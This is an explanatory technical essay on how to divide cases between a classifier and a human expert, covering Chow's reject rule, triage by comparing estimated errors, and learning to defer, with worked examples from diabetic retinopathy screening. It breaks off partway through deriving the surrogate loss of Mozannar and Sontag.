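# Triage by lowest uncertainty and learning to defer: dividing cases between a classifier and a human expert

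## When a classifier should hand a case to a person

A classifier is a computer program that assigns a case to one of several classes. For example, it might label a message as spam or not spam, or a mole as harmless or suspicious. A human expert can often judge the same case, and handing the decision to the expert is called deferral. Researchers who study deferral try to work out which cases a classifier should decide and which it should hand over. Much of their evidence comes from medicine.

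Diabetic retinopathy, in which high blood sugar damages the vessels of the retina, is a typical example. It remains a leading cause of blindness even though doctors can treat it when they catch it early. To look for it, a doctor grades a photograph of the back of the eye from 1 (no disease) to 5 (the most advanced form), and a patient at grade 3 or above needs a specialist immediately. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) studied a classifier that works from the same photographs. The doctors in its data erred on roughly 5.5% of cases and the classifier on about 4%. If a new photograph falls near the line between grades 2 and 3, should the doctor or the classifier decide it?

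The classifier did better than the doctors on average, but its errors were spread unevenly. It made none on about 40% of the photographs and far more than its average on a small set, so giving that set to doctors could reduce the overall error. With the best division that Raghu and colleagues found, the error fell to roughly 3.5%. Part of the gain came from doctors using the time saved on easy photographs to read the rest, which in this data meant several doctors reading one image. One doctor sharing the photographs with one classifier would probably have a higher error. Still, a decision maker that is better overall can be worse on a recognisable part of the cases, so it is worth asking case by case who should decide.

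### Scores, confidence and calibration

Developers train a modern classifier instead of writing its rules by hand. They take a large set of photographs that doctors have already graded and adjust the program's internal settings until its outputs match those grades as closely as possible. For a new photograph, the trained program produces a score for each class. When the only classes are "refer to a specialist" and "don't refer", one number between 0 and 1 is enough, where 1 stands for "refer" and 0 for "don't refer". A number above a chosen threshold, such as 0.5, counts as "refer".

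Confidence is the probability that the classifier gives to its own answer being right. A score of 0.9 yields the answer "refer" with confidence 0.9. A score of 0.2 yields "don't refer" with confidence 0.8. (With two classes and a threshold of 0.5, confidence never drops below 0.5, since the classifier always picks the likelier side.)

These numbers may not be accurate. One can check them by taking all the photographs on which the classifier had a confidence of about 0.9 and counting how many it got right. If it got 90% right, it is well calibrated at that level; if it got only 75% right, it is overconfident. Calibration is this agreement between stated confidence and the observed share of correct answers. A calibrated classifier can still be useless for deciding which photographs a doctor should see. If one patient in five needs a referral, a program that gives every photograph a score of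 0.2 is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for all of them, so it gives no basis for choosing.

Low confidence also catches only some of the cases that a classifier is likely to get wrong. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguous cases from unfamiliar ones. In an ambiguous case the classes overlap, so similar photographs sometimes come from patients at grade 2 and sometimes from patients at grade 3. More training data won't help there, though more information about the patient might. An unfamiliar case differs from anything in the training data, perhaps because a sensor broke or the clinic's patients changed. Most classifiers learn only how the classes differ, not which inputs are common, so their scores can reveal ambiguity but usually not unfamiliarity. For example, a classifier may well give a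 photograph from a faulty camera a confidence of 0.97.

### Coverage and system accuracy

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 photographs. The classifier decides 700 of them and gets 14 wrong, and the doctor decides the other 300 and gets 30 wrong. Coverage, the share of cases the classifier decides, is 70%. The classifier's accuracy on those cases is 98%. System accuracy, the share of all cases decided correctly by either the classifier or the doctor, is 95.6%.

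Now the clinic has the classifier hand 200 more photographs to the doctor. The classifier keeps 500 and gets 5 wrong, while the doctor reads the other 500 and gets 45 wrong. The classifier's accuracy on the cases it keeps rises to 99%, but system accuracy falls to 95%, because the doctor makes 15 errors on the 200 extra photographs and the classifier had made only 9.

A study's choice of measure therefore matters a good deal. Hendrickx and colleagues describe the accuracy-reject curve as standard in the older literature. It plots the classifier's accuracy on the cases it keeps against the share it declines, and by this measure the clinic's change is an improvement. The survey also describes a "combined quality" measure, which counts a success whenever the classifier keeps a case and gets it right, or declines a case it would have got wrong. Neither measure includes the doctor's answers. Mozannar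 and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, include them in a loss that adds the classifier's errors on the cases it keeps to the expert's errors on the cases it defers, as a share of all cases. System accuracy is one minus that loss.

### Chow's reject rule

The oldest rule for declining a case comes from machines that read printed characters. C. K. Chow derived it in 1957 and set out its consequences in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). A character that the machine declined to read went for "rescan or manual inspection".

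Suppose a correct answer carries a penalty of 0, a wrong answer a penalty of 1, and declining to answer a fixed penalty c between 0 and 1. If the classifier's confidence p is the true probability that its answer is right, the average penalty for answering is 1 − p. This is no greater than c when p is at least 1 − c, so the classifier should answer in those cases and decline in the rest.

The prices can be in any currency, because only their ratio matters. If a wrong answer costs a clinic 500 dollars, a correct one nothing, and a referral to a doctor 100 dollars, then c is 100/500, or 0.2. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through this value for two classes. With c = 0.2, the classifier answers "yes" when its score is above 0.8 and "no" when it is below 0.2, and refers everything in between to the doctor. Scores of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the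 same decision, so a classifier can be badly calibrated near the top of its range and still apply the rule correctly, as long as each score falls on the correct side of each threshold.

Chow's rule is optimal in that it declines the fewest cases of any rule with the same error rate. It also caps the error rate, because the machine never classifies a case when its probability of error exceeds c. With two classes, the rule has no effect once c passes one half, because the machine's probability of error is never higher than that.

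The paper is mostly about how many cases a classifier must decline to avoid each error, and the number is high. In one of Chow's examples, two classes overlap, and the machine is always right outside the overlap and right two-thirds of the time inside it. If it answers every case, it errs on one in eight. Declining the whole overlap, which is three cases in eight, removes every error, but the machine would have got two of every three declined cases right. Chow proved that, at the margin, the number of errors avoided per extra case declined is always c. At c = 0.05, the machine would get the next cases it declines right 95 times in 100, so the clinic hands over about twenty of them to avoid a single machine error.

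Chow's rule assumes that the probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities are estimates with errors in them, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. The rule also requires a value for c, the cost of rejecting a case. *Learning with Rejection* suggests the cost of further medical tests, or of routing a telephone call to a human agent. When this cost is unknown, *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) describes an alternative, which is to set a maximum error rate on the cases the classifier accepts and then maximise coverage. These proposals amend Chow's rule, and work as recent as *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) still starts from it as the optimal way to decline.

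### What a fixed cost leaves out

Chow's rule represents the person who takes over by a single number, c, which is the same for every case. That may have been a fair description of a clerk looking at a smudged numeral, but it fits a doctor less well. As an example, we can compare three photographs, using invented but plausible error probabilities and setting c at 0.2.

| Photograph | Classifier's error probability | Doctor's error probability | Chow's rule gives it to | Less likely to err |
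|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.05 | doctor | doctor |
| B | 0.30 | 0.45 | doctor | classifier |
| C | 0.10 | 0.02 | classifier | doctor |

The rule correctly defers A. But it also sends B to a doctor who will do worse than the classifier would have, and it keeps C although the doctor would almost certainly have been right. Changing the threshold c doesn't fix this, because A and B have the same confidence, so any value of c that defers one also defers the other.

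*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives a medical version of photograph B. A melanoma classifier is very inaccurate on tumours without pigment, so it passes them to a doctor. But if the doctor is even less accurate on those tumours, the classifier should decide despite being unsure. Conversely, a confident classifier should sometimes defer to the doctor, for instance when the doctor has private information, meaning knowledge missing from the classifier's input, such as the result of a test the doctor ordered.

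Madras and colleagues also proved exactly when a fixed penalty for deferring is harmless. They compared the usual objective for rejection, which penalizes every declined case equally, with an objective for the whole system, which penalizes a deferred case by the decision maker's loss on it. If that loss is the same for every case, the two objectives coincide once the penalty for deferring has been adjusted. The condition holds for a person who is always right. It also holds for one who errs at the same rate on every case, but that is an unrealistic assumption about an expert. Mozannar and Sontag reach the same result by replacing the expert's loss in their more general formula with a constant c.

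A constant can't distinguish A from B, but it requires no record of how doctors answered past cases, and many clinics have no such record. It can also account for the doctor's time, which the table above ignores. If saving that time matters more than avoiding 8 errors per 100 cases on photographs like C, leaving C with the classifier is the right decision.

### Three replacements, and two words for them

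Proposals differ over what should replace the constant. Raghu and colleagues train the classifier in the ordinary way, estimate separately how likely it and the doctor are to err on each photograph, and compare the two estimates. Mozannar and Sontag object that a classifier trained without information about the doctor can't adapt to the doctor's strengths and weaknesses. They train the classifier and the rule for deferring together, so that the classifier gets good at the cases it will keep. A third option is to combine the doctor's answer with the classifier's instead of choosing between them, on the view that two imperfect readings of a photograph can contain more information than either one. This requires a doctor to read every photograph handled this way, which the other proposals try to avoid.

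Papers use "triage" and "deferral" inconsistently. In a hospital, triage means sorting patients by urgency. Raghu and colleagues use the word "in a general sense" for any process in which some cases go purely to an algorithm and others get human attention. Mozannar and Sontag call models "triage tools" for radiologists while proposing a method of joint training. Madras and colleagues introduced "learning to defer" for models that take the decision maker into account, but they also applied it to a pair of thresholds fitted to an already trained classifier. *When No-Rejection Learning is Consistent for Regression with Rejection* (2023) uses "reject and defer" for the single act of handing a case to humans.

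From here on, triage means estimating the classifier's error and the expert's error separately, then comparing the estimates to decide whether to defer. Learning to defer means training the classifier and the deferral rule together, so that the classifier adapts to the expert. Adding a threshold to a finished classifier doesn't count, even if the method is called learning to defer. The deferral rule is the function that decides whether the classifier or the expert handles a case, before either's answer becomes final. Some papers call this function a rejector, and others call it a triage policy even when it doesn't compare two estimates of error.

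## Triage: sending each case to whoever is less likely to err

The retinopathy classifier erred less often than the doctors, so a hospital comparing averages would give it every photograph. Raghu and colleagues argue that the hospital should decide separately for each photograph. This can also help when the classifier is worse overall, because it may still do better on some photographs. Software can help with this decision, though earlier machines could not. On this view, a system for automating a task should answer each case and estimate how good its answer is likely to be compared with a person's. Raghu and colleagues thought researchers had put far more effort into the answers than into the estimates.

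### Dividing the cases and the doctors' time

The classifier's error on case x is g(x), and the human error is f(x, k), where k is the amount of human effort that goes into the case. A unit of effort might be a number of minutes or one doctor's reading, in which case k = 3 means three doctors look at the photograph. More effort usually lowers the human error, by an amount that varies from case to case. A second doctor probably adds very little on a plainly healthy retina but may add a lot on a subtle case.

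This means that even a hospital without any software has something to optimise. If it has B units of effort, it doesn't have to spread them evenly, and every request for a second opinion is a decision to spend more on one patient than on another. A classifier makes it possible to spend no human effort at all on some cases. The hospital now picks a set S of cases for the classifier alone, leaves the remaining set T to people, and chooses an effort kₓ for each case in T. Raghu and colleagues write the problem like this:

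minimise Σ g(x) over the cases in S + Σ f(x, kₓ) over the cases in T

subject to Σ kₓ over the cases in T ≤ B

Under full automation S contains every case. In a hospital with no classifier, T does.

An exact solution would require knowing how human error falls with effort on each case, and nobody knows that. The paper therefore gives every case in T the same effort. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 photographs and enough staff for 1,000 readings. If the classifier takes 600 photographs, the other 400 get 2.5 readings each on average. In general, if the staff could give each photograph c readings without the classifier, and the classifier takes a share α of the photographs, each remaining photograph gets c/(1 − α) readings on average.

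With that simplification the best division is easy to find. Start with the classifier deciding everything, so that the total error is the sum of g(x) over all cases. Moving case x from the classifier to people changes the total by

τ(x) = f(x, c/(1 − α)) − g(x)

which is the triage score. It is positive when people would do worse than the classifier on that case and negative when they would do better. The starting total is the same however the hospital divides the cases. So for a given α the hospital can't do better than to rank the cases by score, leave the highest-scoring share α with the classifier, and give people the rest. It then tries other values of α and keeps the one with the lowest total error.

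A case's score can change with α, because automating more photographs frees more doctors for each remaining one. If the classifier has a 15% chance of error on a photograph and any single doctor has a 20% chance, the score with one doctor per photograph is +0.05, so the classifier should keep the photograph. If three doctors vote instead and their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104. The score falls to −0.046, so the photograph should go to the doctors.

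### Why the lower error probability should win

We ignore effort for now and assume that one expert reads each deferred case and that the hospital knows exactly how likely the classifier and the expert are to err on each case. The hospital can then minimize the overall error rate by sending each case to whichever is less likely to err. This works because the overall error rate is an average over cases, and no division can do better on any case than the smaller of the two error probabilities.

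Mozannar and Sontag state this as a formal result for any number of classes. The best classifier predicts the most probable class given the input. The best deferral rule sends the case to the expert whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as that prediction.

In theory, the best classifier doesn't depend on the expert, and this is a large part of the case for triage. Whichever cases a classifier keeps, it can't do better than name the most likely class for each. So if the model were flexible enough and had unlimited data, the best classifier for working beside an expert would be the same as the best one for working alone, and ordinary training would lose nothing. Mozannar and Sontag accept this and call the two-step method consistent, meaning that in this ideal setting it arrives at the best possible classifier and deferral rule. Their objection concerns real models, which have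 limited capacity and data.

The result also holds when the expert has information that the classifier lacks. Suppose 100 patients have photographs that look alike, and the best possible reading of the photograph alone is right for 80 of them. A doctor who also knows the patients' medical histories is right for 90. The rule defers all 100 cases to the doctor. It can do so without access to the histories because it depends only on the doctor's success rate on photographs like these.

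Four invented cases show how the comparison works. The last row gives the expected accuracy when the classifier decides every case, when the expert does, and when they divide the cases in each of two ways.

| Case | Classifier's accuracy | Expert's accuracy | Triage gives it to | Deferring the classifier's two least confident cases gives it to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | classifier | classifier |
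| 2 | 0.60 | 0.85 | expert | expert |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.50 | classifier | expert |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.99 | expert | classifier |
| Average | 0.7375 | 0.81 | 0.835 | 0.7875 |

The expert is clearly better overall, yet triage beats the expert by 2.5 percentage points because it leaves cases 1 and 3 with the classifier. Deferring the two cases on which the classifier is least confident does worse than the expert alone, because it defers case 3, where the expert is right only half the time, and leaves case 4 with the classifier, though the expert is almost never wrong there. Deferring the two cases the expert is best at, 4 and 1, is no better, with an accuracy of 0.76.

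The rules would give the same result if the expert's accuracy were the same on all four cases. Ranking the cases by the classifier's confidence would then give the same order as ranking them by the difference between the two accuracies, so a single cut-off on confidence would be enough. Triage is worth the extra complexity only when the expert's accuracy varies from case to case and someone can predict how.

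Experts also have limited time, and a hospital may be unable to defer every case on which they would do better. In *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021) derived the best rule when the share of cases that people can take is capped. Under this rule, the hospital defers a case when the classifier's expected loss exceeds the expert's by more than a threshold t. If the cap leaves room for every case on which the expert is better, t is zero and the rule only compares the two expected losses. Otherwise, t rises until the deferred cases fit under the cap.

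The proof adds a penalty to each deferral. Each case can then again be decided separately, and it goes to the expert only if the expert is better than the classifier by more than the penalty. The penalty is set so that the deferred cases use up exactly the time the experts have.

Suppose the expert in the table has time for only one case. The expert's accuracy exceeds the classifier's by 0.25 on case 2 and by 0.14 on case 4, so case 2 goes to the expert and system accuracy is 0.80. A hospital that used its one deferral on the classifier's least confident case would send case 3 instead. System accuracy would then be 0.725, which is lower than with no deferral.

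The theorem holds for any fixed classifier, including a poor one, and this is probably the most practical part of the case for triage. A hospital that has bought a classifier may have no way to retrain it, but it can still choose which photographs to send it. Okati and colleagues also show when there is something to gain. There has to be a group of cases, which can be small, on which the classifier's average loss is higher than the experts'. (They don't stop at triage themselves, and go on to train the classifier and the deferral rule together.)

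The expert's loss in this rule has to be the loss of the person who will answer, so a hospital that will send the photograph to one doctor should plan for that doctor's error. Okati and colleagues prove, for squared error, that averaging the doctors' opinions first and then measuring the error of the average understates this loss when doctors disagree. If the true grade is 3, and half of the doctors say 2 and the other half say 4, the average opinion is exactly right although every doctor is off by a grade.

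In practice the hospital has to estimate both probabilities, but moderate errors do limited harm. If each estimate is within ε of the true value, a wrong choice lowers the accuracy on that case by at most 2ε, because the rule can only choose wrongly when the true values are within 2ε of each other. In the table, an error of a little over 0.05 in the estimated difference would send case 1 to the expert, but this would lower the accuracy on that case by just 0.05. Case 2 would go to the wrong decision maker only if the error were more than 0.25. If both estimates are too optimistic by the same amount, the errors cancel out. The rule can still do serious harm when one estimate is badly wrong, for instance because the classifier is very confident about a kind of photograph that was missing from its training data.

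### Estimating the two errors

Raghu and colleagues first trained an ordinary image classifier on photographs, each typically graded by one to three doctors. Where the doctors disagreed, the training target was the proportion who chose each grade, so grades of 2, 3 and 3 became one third for grade 2 and two thirds for grade 3. The sum of the classifier's outputs for grades 3 to 5 is a score m(x), between 0 and 1, for referring the patient to a specialist. They set the threshold on this score so that the classifier referred as many patients as the doctors' majority vote did, which keeps the specialists' workload unchanged.

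They then trained two small neural networks to estimate errors, without changing the classifier. Both networks take as input the numbers that the classifier computes from the photograph just before its final output. One predicts whether the classifier's answer will match the doctors' grades. The other predicts whether two halves of the doctors' grades for a photograph will disagree, which they used as a stand-in for doctor error. The triage score is the predicted doctor error minus the predicted classifier error. This score is simpler than the one in their framework because the network for doctors gives one estimate per photograph, regardless of how many doctors will read it.

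Following the framework, the photographs were then ranked by score. The classifier took the top share α, and the available readings were divided equally among the rest, with any spare readings going to the hardest photographs. Where several doctors read a photograph, the majority decided.

The study measured true errors on a smaller test set, in which each photograph has many individual grades and one adjudicated grade. Several doctors agreed on the adjudicated grade after discussing the photograph, and the study treats it as correct. The doctors' error probability on a photograph is the share of its individual grades that fall on the opposite side of the referral line from the adjudicated grade.

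The classifier's error probability is harder to measure, because the classifier gives the same answer every time and its raw scores are poorly calibrated. So Raghu and colleagues varied its threshold. In each of 2,000 rounds, they drew one doctor's grade at random for every photograph, counted the referrals, had the classifier refer the same number of its highest-scoring photographs, and checked each answer. The classifier's error probability on a photograph is the share of rounds in which it got that photograph wrong. This share is close to 0 or 1 unless the photograph's score is near the threshold.

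### Results on the retinal photographs

By these measures, the doctors were less likely to err than the classifier on about 5% of the photographs. The classifier was less likely to err on a larger share, and the two were about equal on others. On a second test set, which had noisier labels and no adjudicated grades, the doctors were less likely to err on around 10%.

Raghu and colleagues tried budgets of one, two and three readings per photograph and got the best results by automating only some of the photographs. The doctors' error rate was 5.5%, and full automation reduced it to 4%. The best triage reduced it further, to roughly 3.5%, adding about a third to the improvement from full automation.

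It is less clear how much of this a hospital could expect. The study ranked the photographs both by the two networks' predictions and by the true error probabilities, which can't be computed without knowing the correct diagnosis. Ranking by the true values did significantly better. The 3.5% is attributed to "optimal triage" in the paper's introduction, which doesn't specify which ranking produced it. If it was the ranking by true values, 3.5% is closer to an upper limit than to a result a hospital could reproduce. Ranking by predicted errors also did better than either full automation or the doctors alone, though by a smaller margin.

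Because of this gap, Raghu and colleagues suggested that better predictions of who will err might now help more than further small improvements in diagnosis. The general pattern looks fairly robust, since it held on the second test set and when they lowered the share of doctors' votes needed for a referral from one half to 0.4 or 0.3.

They also looked for photographs that the classifier could handle without mistakes. When they ranked the test set by the two networks' predictions, the classifier made no errors on the first 44%. When they ranked it by the classifier's own score alone, the figure was 35%.

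These subsets matter if a hospital regards a machine's error as worse than a doctor's. The hospital can build this into the objective by multiplying g(x) by a number λ greater than 1. If the classifier never errs on some group of cases, its weighted error there is zero for any λ, so the hospital can keep automating that group. A comparison of average errors would instead favor giving every case to doctors as λ grows.

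"Never errs" is a strong assumption for new patients, though. The 44% comes from reading down the ranking until the first error, which requires knowing the correct answers, but a hospital would have to choose its cut-off in advance. A run of 1,000 photographs without a mistake is also compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.3%. If λ is 100, a 0.3% error rate counts as much as a 30% error rate among doctors. The error-free share was smaller on the second test set. In one of three training runs there, two misclassified photographs appeared about 10% of the way down the ranking, which reduced the share from 24% to 10%.

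### Better routing or more doctors

Deferring a photograph in this study does two things at once. It replaces the classifier with a doctor, and it usually gives the photograph more doctors than it would have had without triage. The triage score splits accordingly:

f(x, k) − g(x) = [f(x, 1) − g(x)] + [f(x, k) − f(x, 1)]

The first bracket is the effect of routing the photograph to a single doctor, and the second is the effect of the additional readings. Suppose the classifier has a 30% chance of error, a single doctor 20%, and three doctors voting 10.4%. Routing to a single doctor then lowers the chance of error by 10 percentage points, and the two extra doctors lower it by another 9.6. If the classifier's chance of error is only 15%, routing to a single doctor raises the chance of error by 5 points, and the whole benefit comes from the extra doctors.

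Raghu and colleagues report the two effects together. In their triage runs, they always reassign the freed readings to the remaining photographs, so they don't measure the error when each deferred photograph gets a single doctor. A single doctor is more likely to be right than the classifier on only 5% of the photographs. Routing alone would lower the overall error by half a percentage point only if the classifier's error probability on those photographs exceeded the doctors' by 10 percentage points on average. That is quite possible, but a hospital that plans to use the saved time for something else shouldn't count on an error of 3.5%.

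Triage did better than the comparison without a classifier, which used the same total number of doctors' readings but spread them evenly. Concentrating the readings on fewer photographs helps as long as a single doctor is right more often than wrong on them. If each doctor has a 60% chance of misreading a photograph, and their errors are independent, a majority vote of three is wrong 64.8% of the time.

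For each deferred photograph, Raghu and colleagues drew the required number of grades at random from those already on file, so no doctor took part in the triage itself. The doctors had graded the photographs without a classifier first removing the easy ones, and they might grade better or worse if it did. Using stored grades did mean that the researchers didn't have to guess how doctors respond to a classifier's suggestions. In a separate analysis the classifier's answer was also available on the deferred photographs, and the conclusions were the same.

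The objective also doesn't reward saving expert effort, so it suits a hospital that wants fewer errors from the same staff. A hospital that wants to free up its staff needs a penalty for each case the expert reads. Mozannar and Sontag allow for this by adding a penalty to the expert's loss, so the hospital defers only when the expert beats the classifier by at least that amount.

### Two methods under one name

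The simpler ranking, used to find the 35% subset, measures the classifier's uncertainty as m(x)(1 − m(x)). This is 0.25 when m(x) is 0.5, 0.09 when it is 0.1 or 0.9, and zero when it is 0 or 1. The ranking needs no additional networks and uses no information about the doctors. With two classes and a threshold of 0.5, it gives the same order as ranking by the classifier's confidence, so it amounts to Chow's rule with a quota. On the retinal photographs it still beat both full automation and the doctors alone, though ranking by the two networks' predictions did better.

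The paper by Raghu and colleagues contains two methods, and later papers attribute one or the other to them. Mozannar and Sontag credit them with comparing the classifier's confidence with an estimate of the expert's, and call this the "Confidence" method. Okati and colleagues credit them with "score-based triage", which gives people a fixed share of the cases, those where the classifier is least confident, whether or not people would do better on them.

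*Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (Verma and Nalisnick, 2022) appears to use both descriptions. Its review of earlier work describes the method as a comparison of two certainties. Its experiments, which closely follow the set-up of Okati and colleagues, include a "score" baseline under the same name.

In the four-case example, triage with both estimates scores 0.835, while score-based triage, which ranks cases by the classifier's confidence, scores 0.7875 with the same number of deferrals. Score-based triage ignores the expert, so when a new method beats it on a benchmark, that is little evidence that the method would also beat triage with both estimates. Okati and colleagues test something closer to triage with both estimates, which they call "full automation triage". They train a classifier on all the cases in the ordinary way, then fit a separate model to predict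 which cases the best deferral rule for that classifier would hand over.

Even the versions with two estimates differ in how they train the model of the expert. Mozannar and Sontag train theirs on whether the expert's answer matches the correct label, while Raghu and colleagues train theirs on whether doctors agree with one another.

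## Learning to defer: training the classifier for the cases it will keep

Triage applies a deferral rule to a classifier trained in the ordinary way, without changing the classifier. Ordinary training gives every case equal weight, including those that a doctor will decide. But when a photograph goes to a doctor, the classifier's answer doesn't affect the outcome. Supporters of learning to defer want training to give such photographs less weight, so that the classifier gets better at the rest.

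### Charging the system for the expert's mistakes

Madras and colleagues get this effect from their objective for the whole system, which charges each deferred case at the decision maker's loss. Training can't adjust a yes-or-no decision gradually, so the model outputs a probability d of deferring. The expected loss on a case is

(1 − d) × (classifier's loss) + d × (expert's loss)

Raising d slightly changes this total in proportion to the expert's loss minus the classifier's, so training raises d wherever the expert's loss is lower, even where the classifier is fairly confident. Under a constant penalty, it would raise d only where the classifier is weak. The formula also multiplies the classifier's loss by 1 − d, so a case with d = 0.9 has a tenth of the influence on the classifier that it would have at d = 0. The classifier therefore adapts less to cases it is unlikely to decide.

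For this to work, the deferral output has to depend on the case itself as well as on the classifier's score. The simpler method that Madras and colleagues also tried, a pair of thresholds on the score, can't defer one case and keep another with the same score.

They tested the full version on two tasks: predicting whether criminal defendants would reoffend, and predicting whether patients' scores on an index of other illnesses were above zero. The expert was a second neural network given extra information, such as whether the defendant had gone on to reoffend violently. In one experiment, they made this expert unreliable for younger defendants or for male patients by flipping its answers with a 30% probability. That left it less accurate overall than the classifier. Compared with a model trained under a constant penalty, the model trained on the expert's losses deferred more on the reliable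 group and less on the unreliable one. On the defendants, roughly the first 40% of its deferrals raised system accuracy.

This is good evidence that the objective responds to the expert's strengths, though the test was easy because the model could see age and sex in its input. It is weaker evidence for joint training, because the comparison was with a rule that ignores the expert, and triage with a separate estimate of the expert's error would also defer more on the reliable group. Triage can't change the classifier, so the case for joint training depends on how much a different classifier would help.

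To make the system fairer, Madras and colleagues also added a penalty for differences in error rates between two groups, such as black and non-black defendants. They measured those rates on the whole system's decisions. When the simulated decision maker was heavily biased, the model deferred at different rates for the two groups, which partly offset the bias. A developer who adjusts only the classifier can't correct for bias that the decision maker introduces after a case is deferred.

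### Two groups and a classifier that can fit only one

Suppose 60% of a clinic's cases belong to group A and 40% to group B. The expert is right on 95% of A and 55% of B. The classifier is too simple to fit both groups. It can reach 95% accuracy on one, but then its accuracy on the other is only 50%. Ordinary training fits A because A is larger.

| Decision maker | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B | Accuracy alone | System accuracy with the best deferral rule |
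|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 95% | 55% | 79% | – |
| Classifier trained on all cases | 95% | 50% | 77% | 79% |
| Classifier trained on B | 50% | 95% | 68% | 95% |

Triage with the ordinary classifier defers B, where the expert is slightly better, and reaches 79% accuracy, the same as the expert alone. The classifier adds no accuracy because it has learned to handle exactly the cases that the expert already handles well. A classifier trained on B is 9 percentage points less accurate on its own, but when the clinic defers A and keeps B, system accuracy rises to 95%. Both rows use the same deferral rule, which compares error probabilities, so the whole gain of 16 points comes from the change of classifier.

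Mozannar and Sontag illustrate their objection to triage with a similar case. The data contain two groups, and the classifier can only separate classes with a straight line. A line can separate the classes in the smaller group but not in the larger one, where the expert is always right. A line fitted to all the data will probably separate the classes in neither group, so it is best to fit the classifier to the smaller group and send the larger one to the expert. In part of the larger group, the expert relies on information the classifier doesn't have. More data or a bigger model wouldn't help the classifier there, so leaving those cases out of its training loses nothing.

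The advantage in the table depends on the expert having enough time. The 95% arrangement defers 60 cases in 100. If the expert can take only a share d of the cases, the classifier trained on B has to guess on the rest of A, and system accuracy is 0.68 + 0.45d. With the ordinary classifier, it is 0.77 + 0.05d, as long as d is at most 0.4. The two are equal at d = 0.225, so a clinic whose expert can read fewer than about 22 cases in 100 is better off with the ordinary classifier.

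### When ordinary training leaves something to gain

Okati and colleagues give a general condition, their Proposition 4, under which a classifier trained for full automation is no longer the best one once an expert takes some of the cases. The loss on each training case has a gradient, and moving the classifier's settings a small step against that gradient lowers the loss on that case. When ordinary training finishes, the gradients of all the cases sum to zero. The best deferral rule for this classifier then sends some cases to the expert. If the gradients of the deferred cases don't sum to zero, neither do those of the remaining cases, so some small change to the settings will lower the loss on the cases the classifier keeps. The change doesn't affect the loss on the deferred cases, since the expert decides them, so the system's total loss falls.

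The condition fails when the classifier is already as good as possible on every kind of case, because then no kind of case pulls it in any direction. It can also fail if the pulls from the deferred cases happen to cancel out. The condition will usually hold for a classifier of limited capacity. But the proposition only establishes that a better classifier exists, and the improvement could be tiny.

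To look for a better classifier, Okati and colleagues alternate between dividing the cases and training:

1. Train the classifier on all cases.
2. For every training case, subtract the expert's loss from the classifier's loss, and rank the cases by the difference. Keep the lowest-ranked cases for the classifier. These must include every case on which it beats the expert, and enough others to respect the cap on the expert's workload.
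3. Continue training the classifier on the kept cases only.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds.
5. Train a separate model to predict, from the input alone, which cases the final division would defer.

The last step is necessary because the ranking uses the correct label and the expert's recorded answer, neither of which is available for a new patient. The deferral rule applied to new patients therefore only approximates the one used in training, and a poor approximation can undo the gains.

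Okati and colleagues show the effect on a small artificial problem with 72 points. The true values follow one of two S-shaped curves, depending on the interval, but the model can only fit one such curve. With no deferral, the average squared error is 0.0053. Adding the best deferral rule for this ordinary model lowers the error to 0.0020, and training the model under deferral lowers it to 0.0009, so about three quarters of the reduction came from deferral alone. When they paired the specialised model with the rule that suited the ordinary one, the error was 0.0031, higher than the ordinary model's 0.0020 with the same rule. A specialised classifier can be very inaccurate on the cases it was meant to hand over, so it needs a deferral rule that reliably sends them to the expert.

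Under suitable conditions on the loss and the size of the training steps, each round lowers the system's loss, but in general the procedure only reaches a local minimum, a solution that no small change improves. In the two-group example, the ordinary classifier fits A, and the best rule for it defers B, so the next round trains on A again. The classifier becomes slightly better at A, and system accuracy stays near 79%. To reach 95%, the procedure would first have to defer A and keep B, which lowers accuracy until the classifier has learned B. Starting from a classifier trained on the expert's mistakes might avoid this, since 18 of the expert's 21 mistakes per 100 cases are in B.

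### Deferral as an extra class

Mozannar and Sontag wanted a loss that trains the classifier and the deferral rule together and is minimized by the best pair. Training can't minimize the number of errors directly, because the error on each case jumps between 0 and 1 and so doesn't show which small changes to the model would help. Developers instead use a surrogate loss, usually the log loss, −log q, where q is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The log loss is 0 when q = 1 and grows without limit as q approaches 0.

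Simply putting the log loss into the objective of Madras and colleagues doesn't work. Mozannar and Sontag considered a version for several classes in which the classifier's loss is its log loss and the expert's loss is 1 for an error. Suppose there are two classes and a calibrated classifier is right 70% of the time on some kind of case. Its average log loss is 0.61. An expert who is right half the time has an average loss of 0.5, so deferring lowers the objective even though the classifier makes fewer errors. The objective can also lead to too little deferral. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, the classifier's training loss fell to nearly zero while the expert's stayed constant, and the model learned never to defer.

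Their solution treats deferral as one more class. For a task with K classes, the model produces K + 1 scores, and a function called softmax turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1. The outputs for the classes are q₁ to q_K, and the output for deferral is s. The model defers if s is the largest output, and otherwise predicts the class with the largest output.

The loss follows from the cost of each action. Naming the correct class costs 0 and naming any other class costs 1. Deferring costs 0 if the expert is right and 1 if the expert is wrong. Mozannar and Sontag give each action a weight equal to the highest possible cost minus its own cost, and multiply that weight by the action's log loss. Every action that would have been correct then has weight 1, and every other action has weight 0. If y is the correct class, this gives

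loss = −log q_y − [expert is right] × log s

where the bracket is 1 if the expert is right and 0 otherwise. When the expert is wrong, only the ordinary log loss remains. When the expert is right, training pushes up both the correct class and the deferral output, and since all the outputs add up to 1, the two compete.

To find the minimum, consider all cases that look the same to the model. Let p_k be the share of them that belong to class k, and let e be the share on which the expert is right. The average loss is

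−(p₁ log q₁ + … + p_K log q_K) − e log s

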